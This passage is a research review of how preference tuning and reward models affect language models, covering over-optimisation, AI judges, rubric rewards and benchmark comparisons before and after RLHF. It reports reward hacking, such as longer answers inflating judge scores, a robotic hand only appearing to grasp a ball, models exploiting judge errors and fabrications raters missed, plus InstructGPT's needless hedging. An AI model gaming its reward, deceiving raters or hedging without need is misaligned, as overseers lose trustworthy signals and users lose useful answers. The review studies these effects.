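Larger reward models lowered $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The KL penalty did not raise the peak. It had about the same effect as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in direct methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model.

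Fresh comparisons can help correct a reward model's errors. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to score any, so rallies went on and on. Collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds, and the formula must fail if the rounds become too short.

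So the critics' claim that reinforcement learning could raise capability much further depends on how good the reward can get. With a fixed reward model, further training eventually makes the language model worse. Using a larger language model doesn't solve this. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes, and the larger one started with better answers, gained less from training and peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

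### What raters can judge and models can find

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a stand-in whose judgments were correct by definition, but real raters make mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. WebGPT's raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot. Nakano and colleagues required the model to cite web pages so that raters could check its claims more easily, but they point out that this can reward it for picking sources that look convincing over sources that fairly represent the evidence. Preference training can teach a model to produce better answers than its raters could write, but it can't do so reliably when the raters can't tell which answers are better.

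The model also has to produce a better answer before anyone can prefer it. In the racing game Enduro, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had trouble learning to overtake, because random steering seldom gets past another car. Christiano and colleagues' system did better because the contractors tended to favour clips that showed any progress towards overtaking. Such partial credit works only if the model makes partly successful attempts. GPT-3 made no such attempts with WebGPT's browser because it didn't know the commands, so Nakano and colleagues first had to teach it the commands by imitation. Qu's small models needed worked examples for the same reason.

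### AI judges and rubrics

Much recent work tries to improve the reward on tasks where no program can check the answer. One approach is AI feedback, in which a language model rather than a person judges the answers. As *J1* (2025) points out, an ordinary reward model can't improve its judgment by using more computing power on a hard case. A judge that writes out its reasoning can do so by reasoning for longer or by judging the same answer several times.

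*RM-R1* (2025) describes judges of this type. The judge first writes its own list of criteria for a chat request, or works out a solution to a mathematics or programming problem, and then assesses the candidate answers against what it has written. Its developers trained it on examples of good reasoning and then with RLVR. These models beat much larger ones by up to 4.9%, averaged over three tests of judging. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also reports that judges are more accurate when they reason before scoring, and its developers used their judges to select answers and to train language models.

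Another approach is to give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. For a question about a drug, the criteria might include the correct maximum dose and a warning about alcohol. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the reward combines the $k$ criteria, each with its own weight. In simplified form,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y), \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j = 1,$$

where $c_j$ is the answer's score on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. With a single criterion that tests whether the answer is correct, this becomes RLVR. Rubric rewards therefore lie between preference tuning and RLVR, and developers can combine them with both. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which rubric rewards on open-ended questions together with verifiable rewards on closed ones worked better than either alone. It also describes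 rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

These methods help most with the limits on raters. An expert can write a rubric that contains knowledge an ordinary rater lacks, and a judge model can apply that rubric to thousands of answers. The quality of the reward depends on what the expert thought to include in the rubric and on whether the judge applies it correctly. Judges do make mistakes, as *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* showed using planted errors.

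Over-optimisation is harder to rule out. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence of how accurately it will score a language model trained against it, because a long training run can teach the model to exploit the judge's errors. Testing for this requires a curve like Gao and colleagues', with independent experts supplying the true score. Rubrics can help with exploration by giving credit for partly correct answers, much as the contractors did in Enduro, but the language model still has to write something that earns the credit.

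## How much has preference tuning added to language models?

Several developers have compared language models before and after preference tuning. People usually like the tuned models' answers much better, but scores on standard tests change far less and sometimes fall.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT at three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. Their contractors read the models' answers to requests from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

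The test favoured InstructGPT in one respect, because customers had written the requests for earlier versions of InstructGPT. However, the results were similar on requests that customers had sent to GPT-3, and when contractors who had not supplied training data judged the responses.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF did more for helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in size. But RLHF did not give the small InstructGPT the abilities of the large GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, the small InstructGPT got 56% right and the large GPT-3 got 79%, with examples in both prompts. The small model was also much worse at translating French.

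InstructGPT had learned to do what users asked. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 replied in one example with multiple-choice options, but it answered the question in about half of its attempts, so it already had some of the ability. InstructGPT also hedged when it didn't need to. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what a model knows.

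The team also published test scores for each stage of training, which helps to separate the effect of imitation from the effect of preferences. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RL alone | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (true and informative, %) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
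| RTE, inference from a passage (%) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column gives results for the InstructGPT recipe. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of each stage, because RL started from a slightly different SFT model, which was trained for two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16 and also on some pretraining text. RTE has only 277 questions, so a difference of two or three points there could easily be due to chance.

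The largest gain is on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. Imitation barely changed the score, while RL more than doubled it. But the result depends on the prompt. When the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 82% of InstructGPT's answers were true, but only 49% were both true and informative.

RL alone seriously damaged reading comprehension and translation, and mixing pretraining text into the training reversed most of the damage. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues tried penalties up to 100 times their usual strength on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the lost scores never fully recovered and its reward was much lower.

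Some of the loss probably came from the way the model phrased its answers. SQuAD and DROP use the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", the reply "people aged from 25 to 44" has $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, for a score of 0.67. A model that learns to write fuller sentences loses points even when it is right. Without examples in the prompt, InstructGPT trailed GPT-3 by 4 points on SQuAD and 12 on DROP. Examples, which show the model the expected form, closed the first gap and shrank the second to 2 points.

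Ouyang and colleagues wanted to keep such losses small for safety reasons, because developers have an incentive to use the unaligned version of a model if alignment makes it worse at tasks people care about. Critics of RLHF object to much the same property, since every company will want a method that improves the product without reducing the model's ability.

### OpenAI's argument from compute

Tuning GPT-3 took much less compute than pretraining it. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning step took 60, which together equal 1.8% of the pretraining total.

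When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its customers, it described tuning in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. Tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so OpenAI thought it could teach the model little that was new.

The test scores mostly fit this view, but the small amount of compute used in tuning is weak support for it. A little training can matter a great deal if it supplies the right thing, as Qu's 100 worked examples did. InstructGPT's tuning used too little compute to teach it as many facts as pretraining had, but it could still have taught a new skill built from parts that GPT-3 already had.

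### Small models lost and large models gained

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used a simpler method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training because it skips supervised training on human demonstrations. They first trained the model to behave as if it had a prompt describing a helpful assistant, a step they compare to ordinary prompting, and then applied reinforcement learning. The preference data came from crowdworkers, who chatted with models and picked the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour.

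Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, for a range of model sizes. RLHF made the small models worse, which the researchers call a severe "alignment tax". Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed about the same when it did. The researchers call this an "alignment bonus". The larger models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a test of short factual answers.

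Several things could explain the effect of size. Earlier research had found that larger models learn more efficiently from fine-tuning and forget less, and Bai and colleagues think this helped. They had also collected their comparisons from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data suited the large models best. Finally, listing the possible answers in the test prompts tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores.

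Size doesn't fully explain the results, since InstructGPT was more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model and still got worse at reading comprehension and translation. The two groups also used different tests. Most of Anthropic's let a model choose among given answers, while InstructGPT's worst losses were on tests where the model had to write the answer itself.

Anthropic's coding experiment is a better test of whether preference training can improve an ability that the comparisons barely cover. Bai and colleagues applied their usual RLHF, with comparisons that contained almost no code, to models already trained on Python code. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems graded by running the model's solution. RLHF again made small models worse and large ones better. Bai and colleagues presume that the large models had become better at following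 instructions in general.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, they also measured pass@k for $k$ from 1 to 100, keeping each model's best result at each $k$ from ten combinations of sampling settings. The RLHF model did better at every $k$, whereas Yue and colleagues found crossovers with RLVR.

Bai and colleagues found modest gains from RLHF, and a base model with a couple of code examples in its prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model. RLHF also brought no improvement when the prompt contained faulty code, which tends to make a model write more faulty code. These results show that preference tuning need not reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but they give little reason to think that it extended that range for this model.

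### OpenAI's later models

Comparing two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, might show how much reinforcement learning adds to imitating the best answers. OpenAI trained the first by supervised learning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated highly. It trained the second by reinforcement learning against a reward model, which also draws on human judgements.

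But the two models also differ in age, and OpenAI did not publish the data used to train them. If text-davinci-003 learned from more or better comparisons, it could have improved even without the change of method. The InstructGPT paper does not provide the missing details, because it describes different models. OpenAI said in its 2022 announcement that the models it offered to customers used the same human feedback as those in the paper but a slightly different training method.

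OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the RLHF version of GPT-4 with its base model on multiple-choice questions from a range of school and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concludes that GPT-4's ability in exams came mainly from pretraining.

Scores rose on some exams and fell on others after RLHF. On AP Calculus BC, an American exam for advanced school students, the RLHF model scored about nine percentage points lower. That is about four of the 45 multiple-choice questions, so the drop could be chance. The average across exams, which stayed steady, is more informative than any single change.

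Multiple-choice questions test knowledge and some reasoning, but they barely test how well a model follows instructions or organises an answer. They therefore miss most of what InstructGPT's raters noticed. OpenAI also released no details of GPT-4's training method, so the comparison covers everything the company did after pretraining, of which preference tuning may have been only a part.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 on 14 sets of medical questions. Both did well, but the base model scored 3–5% higher. The paper suggests that better fine-tuning might preserve more of the base model's accuracy.

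### Recipes with a checkpoint after every stage

Open models allow a cleaner comparison, because some developers release a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, and anyone can run the same tests on the copies from before and after preference tuning. The Tülu 3 recipe of Lambert and colleagues goes from SFT to DPO to RLVR, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a family of models trained in the same order. The details of the newer models in the table below come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) and *Represented but misread* (2026), two studies that use such copies to track changes from stage to stage.

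| Model | Training after the base model, in order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT on about 939,000 prompts; DPO; RLVR |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | SFT; DPO on about 200,000 pairs; RLVR on about 105,000 prompts |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Think's SFT; SFT on about 2.2 million more examples; DPO on about 260,000 pairs; RLVR |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | RL only, in separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix |
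| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT; RL; DPO; a final alignment stage |

In the OLMo recipes, comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints shows the effect of preference tuning, and comparing the DPO and final checkpoints shows the effect of RLVR. These comparisons need extra care for Olmo 3 Instruct because it starts from the SFT version of Think, so some of its reasoning skill comes from examples written for that model.

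The order of the stages affects how much each seems to contribute. If SFT and DPO can both teach a model to obey a request for three short paragraphs, the gain will appear in whichever stage comes first. One stage can also make a later one more effective, as the worked examples did for reinforcement learning in Qu's experiment. The OLMo recipes therefore show DPO's gain after a particular SFT stage, and that gain might be different in Apertus, where reinforcement learning comes first.

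"Preference" also has a broader meaning in these recipes than it did for InstructGPT. Some of the pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct come from the judgements of a GPT model, so any improvement partly reflects that model's ability to judge responses. A gain from these pairs is evidence that comparisons are a useful training signal, but it is weaker evidence about human feedback.

The training stages can also differ in the damage they do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, each applied directly to a base model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on six general tests outside mathematics by 4–8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged. The study did not test preference tuning, but its result suggests that some of a finished chatbot's losses may come from supervised fine-tuning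 rather than RLHF. InstructGPT's translation score, for example, had already fallen by nearly five points during supervised fine-tuning.

### An alignment tax of 12–16%

A more recent experiment measures the preference stage by itself, on a model with 8 billion parameters. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, took a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already gone through SFT and trained it against a reward model. They used a standard method called RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm judges each answer by how far its reward exceeds the average reward of the others:

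$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

Here, $K = 2$, so this is just the difference between two rewards. The researchers compared RLOO, with and without a KL penalty, to their own method, CFPO.

| Test | SFT | RLOO | RLOO, no KL penalty | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 62.7 | 62.6 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 76.2 | 81.3 | 68.3 | 79.7 |
| ARC, school science | 52.5 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 43.2 |
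| HellaSwag, everyday scenes | 58.4 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 54.2 |
| Winogrande, resolving pronouns | 71.9 | 53.6 | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.1 | 39.2 | 40.6 | 44.1 |
| Average of these six | 60.3 | 53.1 | 50.5 | 57.7 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 59.6 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1 | 6.5 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 20.1 |

The average fell from 60.3 for the SFT model to 53.1 with the KL penalty and 50.5 without it, relative losses of 12% and 16%. These losses don't measure the change from the base model, since SFT may already have raised or lowered the average.

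The loss is uneven. Academic knowledge did not change, and school mathematics improved by 5 points with the KL penalty. Almost all of the loss came from ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande. Bai and colleagues had warned that rigid tests can mislead, because all the permitted answers may be things that an RLHF model would rarely write. HellaSwag, for example, usually scores a model by the probability it assigns to continuations written by others. An RLHF model with its own style may do badly at this and still understand the scene. The table alone can't show how much of the loss has this cause.

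Instruction following improved on one test and worsened on another. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, rated the RLOO model's answers far higher than the SFT model's. But on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys precise instructions, the score fell by nearly 13 points. Answer length explains part of the difference. On AlpacaEval, which also uses an AI judge, RLOO raised the model's win rate from 3.5% to 18.2%, but only from 5.2% to 7.3% after a correction for longer answers. Much of the apparent improvement was the same reward hacking through length that Gao and colleagues had described.

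A small change to the algorithm avoided most of the tax. RLOO and PPO limit each update by "clipping". Let $\rho$ be the new probability of a token divided by its old probability, and let $\epsilon$ be a small number such as 0.2. Once $\rho$ has moved more than $\epsilon$ away from 1 in the rewarded direction, the algorithm stops pushing it further, but nothing pulls it back. For each token, CFPO instead maximises

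$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\rho = 1 + \epsilon$ for a good answer and $\rho = 1 - \epsilon$ for a bad one. Beyond those points, the squared term pushes the ratio back. CFPO lost only 4–5% on the six tests and did about as well as RLOO on Arena-Hard. The 12–16% loss therefore reflects one algorithm with one set of default settings on one fairly small model, and other developers may see much smaller losses.

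### Less varied and less calibrated answers

Preference tuning usually makes a model's answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models gave less diverse answers than SFT models, according to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists low-entropy output as a typical feature of RLHF models, meaning that they concentrate probability on fewer answers.

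The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model has ten jokes and tells each 10% of the time. Raters prefer one of them to each of the others 52% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a reward difference of 0.08. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, so optimal tuning would multiply that joke's odds against each of the others by $e^{0.08/0.02}$, or about 55, and the model would tell it 86% of the time. Real training moves the model toward this optimum but stops short of it.

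Losing variety matters little to someone who wants one good joke, but it hurts people who want many different ideas and developers who rely on variety for further training. Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week on fresh comparisons and worried that the answers would become too similar to be much use in training the next model. They partly avoided this by showing crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

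The same sharpening can spoil a model's calibration. In a well-calibrated model, answers given a probability of 60% are right 60% of the time. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 60% on a certain type of question, and "yes" is correct 60% of the time. If the reward model scores "yes" higher by the same 0.08 points, the ideal tuned model raises its probability to 99%. "Yes" is still correct only 60% of the time, so the model is now badly overconfident.

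OpenAI found that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse, but RLHF doesn't always have this effect. *SuperHF* (2023) reports that RLHF reduced a LLaMA base model's squared calibration error on MMLU from 0.021 to 0.016. In the same paper, RLHF made an instruction-tuned model's calibration worse, while a supervised method that also learned from a reward model improved it. The effect seems to depend on the starting model and the training method.

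### The share that belongs to preferences

InstructGPT gives the most direct estimate of what people gain from the preference stage. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors preferred the finished model to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model about 73% of the time, and to GPT-3 85% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, those rates correspond to leads of 1.0 and 1.7 in log-odds. If these leads are additive, preference training supplied almost 60% of the improvement over GPT-3 and SFT supplied the rest.

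This estimate is rough. The same arithmetic would put GPT-3 with a good prompt slightly ahead of the SFT model, but Ouyang and colleagues rank the SFT model higher. The contractors also ranked answers to more than twice as many prompts as they wrote demonstrations for, and more demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

The size of a model's lead in preference can also differ greatly from the size of its lead in ability. OpenAI found that raters preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's on 70% of 5,214 user prompts. That is slightly less than InstructGPT's margin over its SFT model, though the prompts and raters were different, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. On a simulated bar exam, however, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile and GPT-3.5 around the 10th.

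Preference training by itself has produced smaller and less consistent gains on standard tests. The largest is InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA, which Ouyang and colleagues class as a measure of safety. A critic could also call it a capability gain, since a model that avoids misconceptions is more accurate. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, did not change. On school math problems, the same model gained 5 points under one setting and lost 8 under another. Anthropic's largest model improved modestly at coding.

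Even these modest gains in mathematics and code count as capability externalities under Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition. They are much smaller than one would expect from the 85% preference for InstructGPT, and the losses elsewhere offset some of them. None of these experiments tested whether preference tuning let a language model solve any individual problem that its base model never solves. Anthropic's coding test came closest, but it reported averages over all the problems and stopped at 100 attempts.

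## Could prompting or a few examples get the same from the base model?

A better prompt would give the base model part of the gain from preference tuning. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, adding examples of instruction following to GPT-3's prompt closed about half of the gap with InstructGPT, measured in log-odds. Researchers have since tried to close the rest with a few training examples, better prompts and different ways of sampling.

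### LIMA and its thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach the format.

To make LIMA, researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the researchers wrote most of the others. The questions varied, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA with chatbots from April 2023 on 300 prompts.

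| Compared with | LIMA's answer was as good or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |

OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so the last row supports the view that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. But these models also differ in pretraining, and LIMA may have won partly because LLaMA was a good base model. A cleaner test would have applied RLHF to LLaMA itself.

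Zhou and colleagues' results on live conversation are harder to dismiss. LIMA's training set contained no conversations, yet 45% of its replies in them were excellent. Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised this to 76%, and so few examples could hardly have taught the model to converse from scratch.

### URIAL and its three examples

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares an RLHF model, Llama-2-7b-chat, with its base model token by token. The researchers had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in the answers, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens whose rank changed most were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and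 "Thank", or part of apologies and refusals. Words that carried facts mostly kept their rank.

This suggested that a prompt might be able to supply the style. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, puts a description of a good assistant and three worked examples in front of each request, about 1,000 tokens in all. The model's weights do not change. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety. The averages were:

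| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

Unlike LIMA's, this comparison holds the base model constant. The smaller RLHF model's lead comes almost entirely from safety, where it scored 5.00 and URIAL scored 4.29. URIAL did slightly better on helpfulness at both model sizes.

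URIAL's prompt may contain some of what developers had learned from human feedback, though. Lin and colleagues wrote its examples in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary, and took its description of the assistant from Llama-2-chat. They suspect that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from its reward model. With ordinary examples and no description, Llama-2-7b scored only 3.18.

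The token counts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written, and a few early tokens can steer everything that follows. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write answers, but inserted the token chosen by an RLVR version of the model wherever the two models' first choices differed. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, raised the score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RLVR model's 19.3%.

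The RLVR model usually began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. Most of the gain, however, came from later choices, which depended on the problem. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce it.

### Style saturates before reasoning does

LIMA and URIAL relied on people or language models to judge chatbot answers, and such judges can mistake good style for quality. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1% of the time.

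They also fine-tuned several base models on up to 10,000 examples in mathematics, code, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Scores followed a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ the number of examples and $b$ a constant fitted to each case. If $b$ were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. In mathematics and multi-step questions, the models had learned the required format after about 100 examples, but their reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

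The extra gains Raghavendra and colleagues found count against the claim that a handful of examples is enough for everything. Lin and colleagues had already conceded that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning. But Raghavendra and colleagues used only supervised training, so their results show the value of more demonstrations and don't show that training on preferences would have added the same gains.

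### Counting the bits

The two sides partly disagree because "superficial" has no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the amount of information a model still needs. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

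$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many programs of each type and kept the best. Their figures are therefore upper limits on that minimum.

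With a minimal prompt, none of their three pretrained models got more than 30% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as 545 characters of plain text, raised one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Raising it another six points, to 78.4%, took about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as much information. On this account, LIMA and its critics describe different parts of one curve, where the first gains take very little information and the later ones take much more.

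Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits brought almost no further benefit. Post-training also raised the best score the researchers could reach. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, that score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

Some of this is because the developers of both models had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training. The measure also counts only the finished program, not the data and computing power used to find it. And it treats post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much came from training on preferences.

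Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* that very small changes to a model can be enough for preference tuning alone. They froze a model's weights and used preference pairs to train between 256 and 16,384 extra parameters, which adjust its internal activations as it writes. The results were competitive with DPO's on three tasks, including summarising Reddit posts. However, the models had already gone through SFT or instruction tuning, and the researchers did not match the two methods' data or computing power. The experiment suggests that preference tuning can work by making existing behaviour more reliable, although the method still needed preference data.

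### Facts that a model knows but rarely gives

Reasoning makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned something or is using what it knew. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, avoided this by asking for plain facts, with no working allowed. They trained three models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, and removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training data. The training could not have taught the models the answers to the test. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, still rose by 13 to 16 points:

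| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| SFT | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

With one or two attempts, the trained models did as well as the same models before training did with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed considerably by 256 attempts, much as it does in the pass@k results disputed in research on reasoning. Of the questions whose correct answer never appeared in 128 earlier samples, the trained models still got 6–13% right on their first choice. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had stored many of these facts but gave them very little probability.

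Taking the most common of 32 answers barely helped the model recall the facts, because a model can sometimes give the right answer but give a wrong one more often. If it gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of including the right answer, but the most common answer will usually be wrong. Asking the model to reason first helped more, though less than reinforcement learning did.

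The result is weaker evidence about RLHF than it might seem. The training rewarded correct answers, as in RLVR, although a language model did the checking. DPO, which learned from fixed pairs of answers, added little. All three starting models were instruction-tuned, so earlier post-training may have made some of the facts that reinforcement learning recovered harder to recall. On SimpleQA, a harder test where the models started at about 4–5%, no method made a real difference.

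### Changing only the sampling

Changing how answers are sampled can also improve a base model's performance, without special prompting or further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample each whole answer $x$ in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives it and $\alpha = 4$. This favours answers to which the model already gives high probability.

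Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time, which differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose that opening A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, while opening B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. If we sharpen whole answers by raising their probabilities to the fourth power, A has a weight of $0.4^4$ and B has a weight of $3 \times 0.2^4$, so A is chosen 84% of the time. At the equivalent temperature of 0.25, the weights are $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, and the model chooses A only 16% of the time, because the probabilities of B's three less likely answers are added together before they are sharpened.

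Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose total is unknown. The model drafts a block of 192 tokens. The sampler picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and replaces the old version $x$ with the new version $x'$ with probability

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha} \frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right\},$$

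where $q$ is the chance of proposing one version from the other. It does this ten times, then moves on to the next block. No step requires anyone to know the right answer.

They compared this with GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm, trained on competition mathematics. For two base models, the percentages correct were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, code |
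|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 49.8 | 32.9 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 74.8 | 57.3 | 70.6 | 62.2 |
| RLVR | 78.5 | 53.7 | 74.0 | 56.1 |

On mathematics, the sampler recovered about 86% of RLVR's gain, and on code it did better than RLVR. But lowering the temperature alone, which takes no extra compute, recovered between half and two-thirds of the gain on mathematics. Karan and Du also tested a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, and there the sampler beat RLVR by 60 points on code. That model was already instruction-tuned, and RLVR had made it worse at code, so the margin is weak evidence about base models.

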